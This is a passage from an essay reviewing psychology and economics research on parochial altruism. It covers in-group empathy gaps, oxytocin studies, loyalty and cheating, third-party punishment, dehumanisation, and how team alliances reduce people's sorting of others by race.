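This is a good argument against a single motive that makes people both love insiders and hate outsiders. It is weaker against Choi and Bowles's simulation, which has separate genes for altruism and parochialism. In the simulation's warlike state, about 85% of people have each trait. If the traits were independent, 72% would have both, and in the simulation about two-thirds do. The simulation therefore predicts that both traits are common, but not that generous people are more likely than selfish ones to be hostile. The experiments give far more support for generosity to insiders than for hostility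 to outsiders.

Defenders of parochial altruism can reply that these games are very different from combat. Weisel and Böhm's football fans played for €40, but only six of the 395 received any money, so each fan's stake was worth about 60 cents on average. Nobody risked injury or the loss of land, and no comrade was in danger. How people play for such small stakes may tell us little about what they would do under attack. But if that makes the games a poor guide to hostility, it also makes them a poor guide to generosity, so the objection applies to results that favour the theory as well.

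Combat also removes the option that most players prefer, because a soldier usually cannot help his friends without harming the enemy. The older version of the game is closer to his situation, and 58% of the football fans paid to help their group in that version, even though doing so harmed the other group. Only 23% chose harm in the version that let them avoid it. Many people will therefore accept harm to outsiders when it is the only way to help insiders, but would not seek it out. Choi and Bowles's simulation does not include such reluctant fighters.

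## Does empathy depend on group membership?

The games in the last section show what people do with money, but not how they feel about those who gain or lose it. A football fan who gives nothing to a rival may enjoy the rival's loss or may not care. To tell these reactions apart, psychologists measure how people respond when something good or bad happens to an insider or an outsider.

A man who sees a colleague burn her hand may wince as if his own hand hurt (sharing her feeling), work out that she is frightened as well as in pain (understanding it), and want her to recover (concern). People call all three responses empathy, but a person can have one without another. A torturer may understand pain very well without concern for the victim, and a good nurse can be concerned about a patient without wincing. It matters which response a study measures, because only concern is a wish to help.

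### Needles and faces

In *Do You Feel My Pain?*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2009) scanned the brains of 17 Chinese and 16 white students while the students watched videos of Chinese and white faces being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton swab. They focused on the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which become more active both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, activity in the anterior cingulate increased when participants saw pain in faces of their own race, but not in faces of the other race.

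The students nevertheless rated the pain of both races about equally. They may have understood outsiders' pain as well as insiders' without sharing it as much, or they may not have wanted to admit to a racial difference.

The students' weaker brain response may reflect less attention to the other race's faces rather than less shared feeling, because both regions also respond to many striking events that have nothing to do with pain. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes an experiment by Sheng and Han that fits this explanation. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that responses to another race's pain increased when participants paid attention to what the person was feeling.

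Race also involves familiarity, status and stereotypes, any of which could affect empathy. Zuo and Han (2013), in *Cultural experiences reduce racial bias in neural responses to others' suffering*, found that Chinese people who had grown up in Western countries responded about equally to Asian and white faces in pain. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, cite another scanning study in which white participants responded as strongly to the suffering of Black people as to that of white people. Cikara and colleagues suggest that white Americans empathise less with Asians than with Black people because they see Asians as more competitive. This explanation came after the results, but researchers can test its prediction that competition alone should create a gap in empathy.

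Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of race and group membership by assigning people to mixed-race teams. *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues, 2013) found that participants identified with their new team, but their brains still responded more strongly to the pain of people of their own race, whichever team those people were on. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2018) found an effect of race in the anterior cingulate and an effect of team in the right anterior insula. Sheng and Han found that responses to the pain of people of another race increased when those people joined the participant's team. Sharing a team can therefore change these responses, but not reliably.

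### Taking pain for a rival

In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010) tested whether people with stronger brain responses were more willing to help, which Xu and colleagues had not done. Football fans watched a fan of their own team or a rival team experience pain. They could then reduce his pain by enduring some themselves.

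The best predictors of helping a fellow fan were the participant's anterior insula response to his suffering and the concern the participant reported. The best predictors of refusing to help a rival were a low opinion of him and activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to rewards.

Helping in this experiment was altruistic because it hurt the helper. The results also suggest that people may refuse to help a rival because they enjoy his suffering, not only because they lack empathy for him. But the nucleus accumbens also responds to surprising or important events, so its activity doesn't prove that the fans felt pleasure. The sample was also small, which often makes brain activity appear to predict behaviour better than it does.

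### Pleasure in other people's misfortunes

Real football clubs have histories that could explain this hostility. Cikara and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to new teams. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Schadenfreude in Gaza*, they ran experiments with almost 500 participants, asking how good or bad people felt about events in the lives of insiders and outsiders. The events had nothing to do with the contest between the teams, so nobody gained from an outsider's bad luck.

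Cikara and colleagues count feeling bad about another person's misfortune, or good about their success, as empathy. This is close to sharing a feeling and does not require a wish to help. The opposite reactions are *Schadenfreude*, pleasure at someone's misfortune, and *Glückschmerz*, displeasure at their good fortune. When teams competed directly, participants felt less empathy and more *Schadenfreude* and *Glückschmerz* toward outsiders than toward insiders.

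A second experiment added people who belonged to neither team. Participants should have felt more empathy for insiders than for these unaffiliated people if they were unusually warm towards insiders, and less empathy for outsiders than for the unaffiliated if they were hostile towards outsiders. The results fitted hostility better than warmth.

This seems to conflict with the 42-country study, in which people gave foreigners about as much as they gave strangers of unknown nationality. The results probably differ because the teams were competing and the countries were not. *Giving peace a chance* (Shamay-Tsoory et al., 2013) reports a similar pattern. Israeli Jews empathised as much with Europeans in pain as with other Israeli Jews, but less with Palestinians, so empathy was lower for adversaries but not for all outsiders. The two kinds of study also measure different things, since someone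 can enjoy a stranger's bad luck without giving anything up and still be unwilling to cause it.

Once the teams were competing, the gap in empathy was hard to remove. Telling participants that their team had pulled ahead, or that the other team was no longer a threat, did not reduce it. The gap shrank when participants saw a diagram of social connections that made each team look less like a single unit.

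*(Not) part of the team* found the same hostile emotions in South Africa, where 60 participants rated events that happened to members of their own team, the Eagles, and another team, the Leopards. After removing variation due to other factors in the analysis, team membership accounted for 64% of the variation in pleasure at physical pain, 22% in pleasure at emotional distress and 33% in displeasure at good fortune. These figures are high partly because each participant rated both teams, which let the analysis remove stable differences between people. They show that participants consistently responded differently to the two teams, but they don't measure how much pleasure anyone felt.

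### Why an empathic person may not help outsiders

Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) asked whether the gap between empathy for insiders and for outsiders affects how people treat real out-groups. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, they surveyed Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about Muslim refugees, and Greeks about Germans. They measured how participants felt about good and bad events happening to members of each group. They also measured general empathic concern, the tendency to care about people in need whoever they are.

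People with a larger gap between their empathy for the in-group and for the out-group were less willing to help the out-group and more willing to let it come to harm. Pacific Standard's *The Many Sides of Empathy* (2018) gives donating to charity as an example of help, and refusing aid that could prevent a terrorist attack as an example of passive harm. In all three populations, empathy for the out-group was associated with more help and less harm, and the opposite was true of empathy for the in-group. Both effects were statistically significant even after Bruneau and colleagues took general empathic concern into account.

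Opposite effects would explain why general empathy predicts so little. Suppose that a person's willingness to help outsiders is

0.4 × (empathy for outsiders) − 0.3 × (empathy for insiders)

These weights are invented. Someone who scores 6 for insiders and 5 for outsiders has a willingness of 0.2. Someone who scores 4 for both has a willingness of 0.4, despite feeling less for everyone. If a training course raised both of a person's scores by 1 point, their willingness would rise by only 0.1, because the higher insider score would offset most of the gain from the higher outsider score.

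The surveys don't show that caring about insiders makes people hostile to outsiders, because some people choose high numbers on every question. If two people both score 5 for outsiders, but one scores 7 for insiders and the other 5, the first may use higher numbers in general and feel less for outsiders than his score suggests. Empathy for insiders would then seem to reduce helping of outsiders even if it had no effect. People who already oppose refugees may also avoid feeling sorry for them, so low empathy could be a result of their opposition rather than its cause.

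General empathy mattered more in other studies. PsyPost's *How empathy and race shape American attitudes toward refugees* (2026) reports on research in which general empathy was the strongest predictor of support for refugees. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* found that xenophobia reduced compassion for outsiders less among people who were generally more empathic. General empathy may therefore help outsiders, even if the gap between people's empathy for their own group and for outsiders is often a better predictor of how they will treat a particular group.

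Strong ties to one's own group don't always reduce sympathy for others. In research that PsyPost describes, white Americans who felt that their own success depended on that of their racial group were less supportive of refugees, while Black Americans who felt the same about their group were highly supportive.

Group membership can affect helping even when it doesn't affect empathy. In two experiments in *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006), empathy had a stronger effect on people's intentions to help when the person in need belonged to their own group. Cikara and colleagues list this work among the few studies that found no gap in empathy itself. People may feel sorry for an outsider but think someone else should help.

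### Does oxytocin make people parochial?

If empathy and loyalty towards insiders evolved together with hostility towards outsiders, a single biological mechanism might control all three. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues proposed oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and the bond between mother and infant, as that mechanism.

In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans* (2010), men sprayed oxytocin or a placebo into their noses without knowing which it was. They then played games much like Halevy and colleagues', in which players could help insiders with or without harming outsiders. Oxytocin made the men more willing to help insiders, but no more willing to harm outsiders when they could avoid it. However, it made them less cooperative towards outsiders who threatened their group. De Dreu and colleagues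 called this pattern "tend and defend".

*Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011) extended the claim to attitudes. In some of its experiments, Dutch men had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Those who took oxytocin favoured people with Dutch names over people with foreign names. Across the five experiments, oxytocin affected favouritism towards insiders more clearly than hostility towards outsiders.

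Later studies found varied effects. In *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, increases both parochial and universal altruism*, Israel and colleagues (2012) found that oxytocin made people more generous both to their own group and to a larger community that included another group. In Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues' experiment, it increased Israeli Jews' empathy for Palestinians. Zhang and colleagues (2019), whose team included De Dreu, reported in *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack* that it helped groups to attack others, not only to defend themselves. A theory that oxytocin's effects depend on the situation could explain each result, but it predicts very little because it allows for increased favouritism, generosity, defence and attack.

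Chance may explain much of the disagreement. Walum, Waldman and Young estimated in *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for the Interpretation of Intranasal Oxytocin Studies* (2016) that a typical oxytocin study of healthy people had 49 participants and tested for an effect of about d = 0.28. Such a study would detect a real effect of that size only about 16% of the time. Studies that did detect it would usually overestimate it, because only a large difference is statistically significant in a small sample. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would require about 400 participants.

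Failed experiments were also less likely to be published. In *Is There a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?*, Lane and colleagues (2016) combined the results of eight oxytocin studies from their own laboratory, with 453 participants. They found no reliable effect, although most of the papers they had published reported one. Declerck and colleagues (2020) tested 677 men in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* and found that oxytocin did not make them more trusting. This experiment did not test favouritism, so it doesn't directly refute De Dreu and colleagues. But their hypothesis drew partly on the claim that oxytocin generally increases trust, which the experiment undermines.

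It is also unclear how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain. *Intranasal Oxytocin: Myths and Delusions* (Leng and Ludwig, 2016) argues that very little does, while a good deal enters the blood. Lee and colleagues (2020) gave monkeys chemically labelled oxytocin through the nose and found some of it in their brains (*Labeled oxytocin administered via the intranasal route reaches the brain in rhesus macaques*). This shows that the hormone can get there, but not that the usual human dose is enough to change behaviour.

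As of 2026, the idea that oxytocin makes people parochial is still a hypothesis, with weaker support than popular accounts of the "love hormone" suggest. Confirming it would take a preregistered study of group favouritism on the scale of Declerck and colleagues' study of trust. Parochial altruism could have evolved even if the hypothesis is wrong, since Choi and Bowles's simulation does not depend on oxytocin.

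### Is empathy parochial by nature?

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy, which he defines as feeling what we think another person feels, is a poor guide to what we should do. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses our attention on one person at a time, usually someone near, attractive or similar to us. A single suffering child moves us more than a statistic about thousands. Empathy can also make us cruel, since sharing a victim's pain makes us want to punish whoever we blame for it. Bloom instead recommends compassion, which he defines as caring about people without sharing their feelings, guided by reasoning about what would help them most.

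An experiment in *Immorality from empathy-induced altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) supports part of his argument. Participants heard about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those who listened objectively moved her up, compared with almost three-quarters of those who imagined how she felt. Sheri shared no particular group with the participants, so empathy can produce favouritism even without a group.

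Bloom is right that empathy is selective, but compassion probably wouldn't be much fairer. *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* found that the gap between empathy for in-group and out-group members came mainly from "other-focused" empathy, which is closer to concern than to shared distress. People can be as selective in their concern as in the pain they share, so the remedy for bias in Bloom's proposal is the reasoning rather than the compassion.

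Several findings suggest that the gap in empathy between group members and outsiders depends on what people want, fear and notice. In *Incidental Fear Reduces Empathy for an Out-group's Pain* (2019), Chinese participants felt less concern for people of another race in pain after seeing frightening pictures of animals, which were unrelated to race. Fear had a similar effect on concern for students from another school. The paper argues that the gap depends on whether outsiders seem threatening, not simply on their being outsiders.

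People also empathise more with an outsider when they know what that person is thinking. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015), in *Minding the Gap*, found that short descriptions of individuals reduced the empathy gap between competing teams, especially when they covered the person's thoughts and feelings. Participants seem to have paid less attention to each person's team. *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* tested whether people ration empathy because they think it is limited. The researchers persuaded some of 200 American participants that empathy is unlimited, which increased their empathy for Syrian refugees who had survived torture.

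Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) showed that experience with one outsider can affect empathy for another. In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, participants expected painful shocks, and another person could give up money to spare them. This helper was an insider for some participants and an outsider for others. After just a few helpful acts from an outsider, participants' brains responded more strongly to the pain of a different member of the same out-group. Gratitude or relief in general cannot explain the change, because the comparison group received just as much help, but from an insider.

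The researchers explain this by a simple rule of learning:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the other person helps and 0 if not. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's expectation of help is 0.70 for an insider and 0.20 for an outsider, and that the learning rate is 0.25. One helpful act raises the expectation to about 0.78 for the insider and to 0.40 for the outsider. Help from an outsider can have a larger effect because it is more surprising. In the experiment, people whose anterior insula responded more strongly to this surprise later showed a larger increase in empathy.

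The same learning rule could create an empathy gap between groups as easily as remove one, because someone who expects kindness and meets hostility will lower his expectations. It might even produce a preference for outsiders. *Culture, Sex, and Group-Bias in Trait and State Empathy* cites a study in which Chinese participants empathised more with another ethnic group's happiness than with their own group's, but more with their own group's sadness.

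These results count against the idea that people inherit a fixed lack of empathy for outsiders. They are compatible with a more flexible evolved disposition to empathize with those who help us and withdraw empathy from those who compete with or frighten us. This disposition would have been useful in a world like Choi and Bowles's, where a neighbouring group might trade in one generation and attack in the next. But people could also learn to respond this way from ordinary rewards and punishments, without any disposition specific to groups.

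The racial gap in empathic responses is especially weak evidence of an adaptation to war. The rival groups in Choi and Bowles's simulation are neighbours who speak the same language, and they would have looked much alike. Selection in such wars could have made people look for signs of who was on their side, but it could hardly have prepared them to ignore the pain of people from another continent, whom they never met.

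## Do loyalty and moral anger depend on group membership?

Unlike empathy, which anyone can feel for a complete stranger, loyalty is always to a particular person or group, such as a friend, a team or a country, so it is partial by definition. Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), in *Blind loyalty?*, define it as a principle of partiality that gives others reason to expect sacrifice and trustworthiness. Loyal people act in their group's interest because they think it is right, whether or not they like the other members.

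We therefore already know that loyalty favours insiders, but psychologists have had to find out how it makes people treat outsiders. A loyal nurse may work extra shifts for her hospital without harming any other hospital, while a loyal soldier may shoot prisoners to avenge his friends.

### Is loyalty a basic part of morality?

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham think so. According to their moral foundations theory, evolution prepared people to learn five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. On this view, loyalty helped our ancestors hold together coalitions that competed with others.

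Researchers measure these concerns with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. People rate how much betrayal of one's group matters when they judge right and wrong, and say whether they agree with statements like "People should be loyal to relatives who have done wrong." The loyalty questions combine family, team and country, so someone who is loyal only to family may get the same score as someone who is loyal only to country. None of the questions is about how to treat outsiders.

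Psychologists disagree about whether loyalty is a separate foundation. People who score high on loyalty also tend to score high on authority and sanctity, and some researchers treat the three as one "binding" concern with holding groups together. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested the questionnaire in 27 countries and found the answers did not fit five separate foundations well. Haidt, Graham and their colleagues published a revised version in 2023 that divides fairness in two but keeps loyalty. These analyses can show which answers go together, but not whether loyalty evolved separately.

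Smith, Aquino and colleagues found in *The Moral Ties That Bind . . . Even to Out-Groups* (2014) that people who scored higher on the binding concerns were more willing to support the torture of out-group members. The link was weaker among people who saw being moral as central to who they were. This is a correlation with all the binding concerns combined, so it doesn't show the effect of loyalty alone.

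### When does loyalty make people cheat?

Hildreth and colleagues tried to change people's loyalty directly. They put students into groups of three. Some groups discussed loyalty for ten minutes and signed a pledge to each other, and the rest discussed globalisation. Each student then had five minutes alone to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10. Each pair a student claimed earned 25 cents for every member of the group. The students reported their own scores and threw away their worksheets, which the experimenters later recovered and checked.

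Loyalty made the students more honest. In the first experiment, 20% of those who had pledged loyalty overstated their scores, compared with 44% of the others. In the second, the figures were 15% and 43%. The pledge also mentioned honour and integrity, which could explain the difference, so a later experiment used a pledge that mentioned only loyalty. Of the students who took this pledge, 24% cheated, compared with 21% of those who discussed loyalty without pledging and 50% of the rest.

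Hildreth and colleagues think that loyalty reminds people of other virtues. Students who had discussed loyalty were more likely to complete unfinished words as words related to ethics. But the comparison groups discussed globalisation or the weather, so a discussion of kindness or courage might have had the same effect.

In three further experiments, some participants also read a message stressing that they were competing with two other groups for a bonus. The table gives the percentage who cheated. The fraternity members rated their own loyalty, and the experimenters assigned some of the online participants to pledge loyalty.

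| | Competition not stressed: loyal | Competition not stressed: others | Competition stressed: loyal | Competition stressed: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternity members | 23% | 55% | 66% | 42% |
| Online, first experiment | 31% | 65% | 51% | 60% |
| Online, second experiment | 40% | 66% | 60% | 56% |

According to the paper's abstract, loyal people cheated more when competition was high. They cheated more than loyal people who had not read the message about competition, but the evidence that they cheated more than people who were less loyal is weak. Among fraternity members, that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it was weaker when the analysis used the full range of loyalty scores. In the two online experiments combined, 56% of loyal participants and 58% of the others cheated under competition. Competition seems to have made loyal people about as likely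 to cheat as others, rather than less likely.

When groups competed, cheating could cost another group its bonus, so these three experiments come closest to testing how loyalty affects outsiders. But the participants knew nothing about their rivals and had no particular reason to dislike them.

Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the loyalty paper, later faced allegations of data fraud over other work, and journals retracted several of her papers. She denies the allegations, and the loyalty paper was not one of the four at the centre of them. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes the effect on her colleagues. The website Many Co-Authors collects her co-authors' accounts of where their data came from but does not check them. I would put limited weight on the exact percentages until an independent team repeats the experiments.

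Loyalty can also lead to wrongdoing when there is no rival group. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014) argue that conflict between loyalty to one's own group and fairness to everyone is a powerful source of corruption. One of their examples is a businessman who embezzles money for his struggling family. He wrongs his employer, but perhaps not out of selfishness or ill will.

Loyalty can also extend beyond a group. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) reports on research by Berry and Hildreth, who found that people supported a stranger because someone they were loyal to did. This kind of loyalty can lead people to defend a stranger even if he has done wrong.

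### Whose losses do people punish?

Unlike loyalty, moral anger, or anger at wrongdoing, isn't defined in terms of a group. Someone could be just as angry about a theft from a foreigner as about a theft from a neighbour, but in practice people often aren't. In *Pursuing moral outrage* (Batson, Chao and Givens, 2009), Americans read about the torture of a soldier. Participants judged the torture wrong whether the soldier was American or foreign, but were much angrier when he was American.

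Economists use third-party punishment to study how people respond to wrongdoing. *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* defines this as harming someone for breaking a social norm when the offence did not directly affect the punisher. *Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes the results of a third-party punishment experiment that Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran with the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, two peoples in Papua New Guinea who were not hostile to each other.

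Each game had three players. The giver received 10 kina, about a good day's wages, and could share any of it with the recipient, who had nothing. The third party received 5 kina and could spend 1 or 2 kina to punish the giver, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. Players knew each other's group but not each other's identity. Before learning what the giver had done, the third party chose a punishment for each of the 11 amounts the giver could have shared, from 0 to 10 kina.

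Neither the third party who punished nor the recipient got anything from the punishment. Only the larger punishment made keeping everything less profitable than splitting equally. A giver who kept everything had 7 kina left after the smaller punishment and 4 after the larger one, compared with 5 after an equal split.

With two groups, there are four ways to divide the three players:

| Who belongs to the same group | Punishment for giving little |
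|---|---|
| Recipient and third party | Highest |
| All three players | High |
| Giver and recipient | Low |
| Giver and third party | Low |

Third parties punished stingy givers much more when the recipient was from their own group. The giver's group mattered less, although third parties were somewhat more lenient towards givers from their own group. Givers expected this leniency and gave less when the third party was from their own group.

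Third parties punished a mean giver most when he belonged to another group and the recipient belonged to theirs. They seem to have treated sharing with their own group as everyone's duty, and cared much less whether anyone shared with outsiders. These results rule out the idea that people think the duty to share applies only within a group. If they did, a giver from another group would have owed the recipient nothing, and third parties would have had no reason to punish him.

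*Beware of the Others?* mentions one possible reason: a group known for avenging its members may be safer from attack. The punishers in this experiment were anonymous, so they could not earn such a reputation, but they may have brought the habit from everyday life.

Givers also felt less obliged to outsiders. Bernhard and colleagues estimated that if people had expected no punishment, they would have given 57% of the average gift when the recipient belonged to their own group, but only 20% when the recipient did not. Koch and Kaiser (2025), in *How Does In-Group Observation Influence Intergroup Cooperation?*, found that people in Bougainville, another part of Papua New Guinea, cooperated less with members of other communities than with their own even when no important member of their community was watching.

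Still, participants gave something to outsiders and sometimes paid to punish people who had treated outsiders badly. Choi and Bowles cite the experiment as evidence of human parochialism, but Bernhard and colleagues consider this behavior toward outsiders puzzling for theories in which altruism spreads because some groups wipe out others. Spending money to defend a rival's norms would be a waste in such a contest. Bernhard and colleagues also found no vindictive punishment, in which people punish outsiders merely for being outsiders.

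### When does the bias appear in children?

Children punish wrongdoers as early as eight months old, if looking counts as punishment. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) showed eight-month-olds figures on a screen and made a stone crush whichever figure the infant looked at. The infants looked more at figures that had behaved badly. The experiments did not test whether group membership affected the infants' choices.

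In *Development of in-group favoritism in children's third-party punishment of selfishness* (2014), Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken put six- and eight-year-olds into new groups and let them give up something of their own to punish children who had refused to share. The six-year-olds punished more when the selfish child was an outsider, and also when the victim was an insider. The eight-year-olds punished more often overall. They still punished selfish outsiders more, but were equally willing to punish on behalf of victims from either group.

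The adults in Papua New Guinea were more biased about victims than about wrongdoers, which is almost the reverse of the eight-year-olds' pattern. Age may not be the reason, because the children had been in their groups for only minutes, whereas the adults had belonged to their peoples all their lives and probably depended on them for protection.

*The Development of Intergroup Cooperation* found no group bias in how fairly children between 4 and 9 divided things with another child. But when the children could hand out unpleasant items, they gave more to outsiders, mainly because the younger boys did. Adults in the games with football fans and students were more reluctant to harm outsiders than to leave them out of a benefit. If the younger boys are typical, people may have to learn that reluctance.

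### Can people feel guilty towards outsiders?

Guilt makes people apologise, repair damage and avoid doing the same thing again. Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton argued in *Guilt* (1994) that its main function is to protect close relationships, which would explain why people feel more of it when they hurt a friend than when they hurt a stranger. But people also report what psychologists call collective guilt, which is guilt about things that other members of their group have done, even before they themselves were born.

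Doosje, Branscombe and colleagues studied collective guilt in *Guilty by association* (1998). Dutch students read about their country's colonial rule in Indonesia. When the account included both good and bad aspects, those who identified strongly with the Netherlands felt less guilt than those who identified weakly. Attachment to a group therefore seems to reduce collective guilt, at least when the facts leave room for excuses. People have to see themselves as Dutch to feel guilty about what the Dutch did, but those who care more about being Dutch also have more reason to prefer a favorable account of it.

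Another way to avoid guilt is to think less of the victims. Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, told some participants that their own group was responsible for mass killings, such as those of Native Americans. These participants credited the victims with fewer of the emotions usually thought unique to humans. This lower opinion of the victims came after the violence, so it could not have caused the violence.

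### Do people see their enemies as less than human?

Many writers on genocide assume that seeing people as less than human makes it easier to kill them. In *The Ascent of Man* (2015), Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues introduced a direct way to measure whether people see others as less than human. They showed participants the familiar picture of an ape gradually becoming an upright human and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how evolved various groups seemed.

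Many people rated other groups below their own. Lower ratings predicted support for torture and violent retaliation, even after the researchers accounted for ordinary dislike. Ratings of Muslims also fell just after Islamist attacks in Boston and London. This suggests people may dehumanise a group because they are angry with it, which makes it harder to tell how much dehumanisation adds to their hostility.

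The psychologist Harriet Over disputes the larger theory in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). She points out that people also compare those they love to animals, and that hostile propaganda often attributes distinctly human faults to its targets. Nazi propaganda called Jews vermin, but it also accused them of treason, greed and conspiracy. In a related series of experiments, Enock and colleagues (2021) found that people saw out-groups as having fewer good human traits but more bad ones. Earlier researchers who asked mostly about good traits could therefore have mistaken dislike for a denial of humanity.

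Over's objection fits what we know about moral anger. We resent a traitor because we think he understood what he was doing and could have done otherwise, so anger at an enemy requires us to see him as a responsible person. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017) that dehumanising descriptions made people more willing to harm strangers for money, but no more willing to harm them for behaving immorally.

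Dehumanisation may therefore help to explain cruelty for gain and indifference to victims afterwards. It is less likely to explain why someone risks his life to attack people he thinks have wronged his group. The parochial altruist in war is probably more like this attacker than like someone who is cruel for gain.

### Do these emotions share one boundary?

A person can feel one moral emotion on an outsider's behalf but not another. Suppose a Wolimbka man sees a Ngenika man cheat another Ngenika. Judging by the experiment, the Wolimbka man would probably do little about it. If his own people had robbed the victim, he might feel guilty and want to repay him. If the victim were a friend's friend, he might take the victim's side out of loyalty.

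Group membership also affects each emotion differently. Third-party punishment in Papua New Guinea depended mainly on the victim's group, while collective guilt depends on the wrongdoer's group. Strong attachment to a group seems to increase loyalty and reduce guilt.

This comparison draws on Papua New Guineans, American students and children, and Dutch students, so some of the differences may come from culture or age. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure several of these emotions in the same people, towards the same outsiders. But the results don't seem to come from a single trait such as the parochialism in Choi and Bowles's simulation, which makes a person hostile to every other group.

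## Can people come to treat outsiders as insiders?

Before people can feel loyal to their own side or angry on its behalf, they have to know who is on it. They could go by kinship, by something visible such as skin colour, or by signs of who supports whom in a quarrel. People cannot change their relatives or their skin colour, but they often change allies. If people use alliances to decide who belongs to their group, outsiders can become insiders fairly easily.

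Kinship alone cannot explain whom people favour, because the boys in Tajfel's experiments and the German football fans favoured unrelated people. The effects of visible markers such as race are harder to separate from those of alliances, because in many societies people of the same race also live, work and vote together.

### Race and basketball shirts

Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, proposed that people keep track of alliances, and that they notice race only because it helps to predict them. Psychologists had long thought that people automatically register a stranger's race, sex and age. Kurzban and colleagues doubted that evolution had prepared anyone to notice race, because foragers travelled on foot and rarely moved their homes more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met a person of another race. But foragers did need to know who would side with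 whom in a fight.

Researchers showed students photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had fought each other the season before. Each team had two Black and two white players. The men argued about the fight in 24 sentences, each shown beside the speaker's photograph for 8.5 seconds. The students then took a surprise test of who had said what. Their mistakes showed how they had categorized the men, because people who categorize a speaker as white tend to confuse him with other white men.

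The strength of this sorting is measured by r, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if people confuse speakers equally often within and across categories. When all the men wore the same colour and only their words revealed their teams, r was 0.67 for race and 0.31 for team. When each team had its own colour, r fell to 0.49 for race and rose to 0.79 for team. With a new set of photographs, the same change reduced r for race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

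Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, ran a preregistered replication of the experiment and also found that sorting by race fell. But Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, pointed out that both versions of the original experiment had racially mixed teams and differed only in the shirts. The experiment therefore showed how shirts affect sorting by race, not how alliances do. A standard statistical correction had also biased the figures.

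Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. Some saw the same faces and shirts, but with hostile remarks unrelated to teams. He also ran every version with men and women in place of Black and white players.

| | Sorting by race (r) | Sorting by sex (r) |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, shirt colours visible in the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

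The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because students could match a remark to a shirt without remembering the speaker. In the middle two rows, which avoid this problem, sorting by race fell by about a third. With football teams, sorting by sex hardly changed, and with basketball teams it fell much less than sorting by race did, so the students weren't simply too busy with the teams to notice anything else.

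Alliances can reduce sorting by race even without an enemy. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) presented speakers as members of charity groups, all wearing identical grey shirts. Signs of who cooperated with whom cut sorting by race almost in half when the speakers were men and eliminated it when they were women.

These results support the alliance explanation of why people notice race, but they measure mistakes in a memory test, not discrimination. People may stop sorting by race for a few minutes and still favour their own race when they have something to give. In one of the brain-scanning experiments on empathy, for example, people on racially mixed teams still responded more strongly to the pain of people of their own race. The students also kept dividing the men into two groups, though they relied more on team and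 less on race to do so.

### Christians and Muslims on one team

Cooperating with other people, rather than just watching them do it for a few minutes, might change how a person behaves. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when members have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of authorities. A football team comes close to meeting all four conditions.

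The militant group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and its offensive drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes two-month football leagues that Mousa organised for these displaced Christians. She recruited 42 amateur teams and gave each three extra players, randomly assigning whether those players were Muslims or fellow Christians.

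Christians who had played with Muslims treated other Muslims in the league better:

- They were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize.
- They were 13 points more likely to accept a place on a mixed team the next season.
- Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

Some of the training involved only old teammates who had stayed together, but 15% of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

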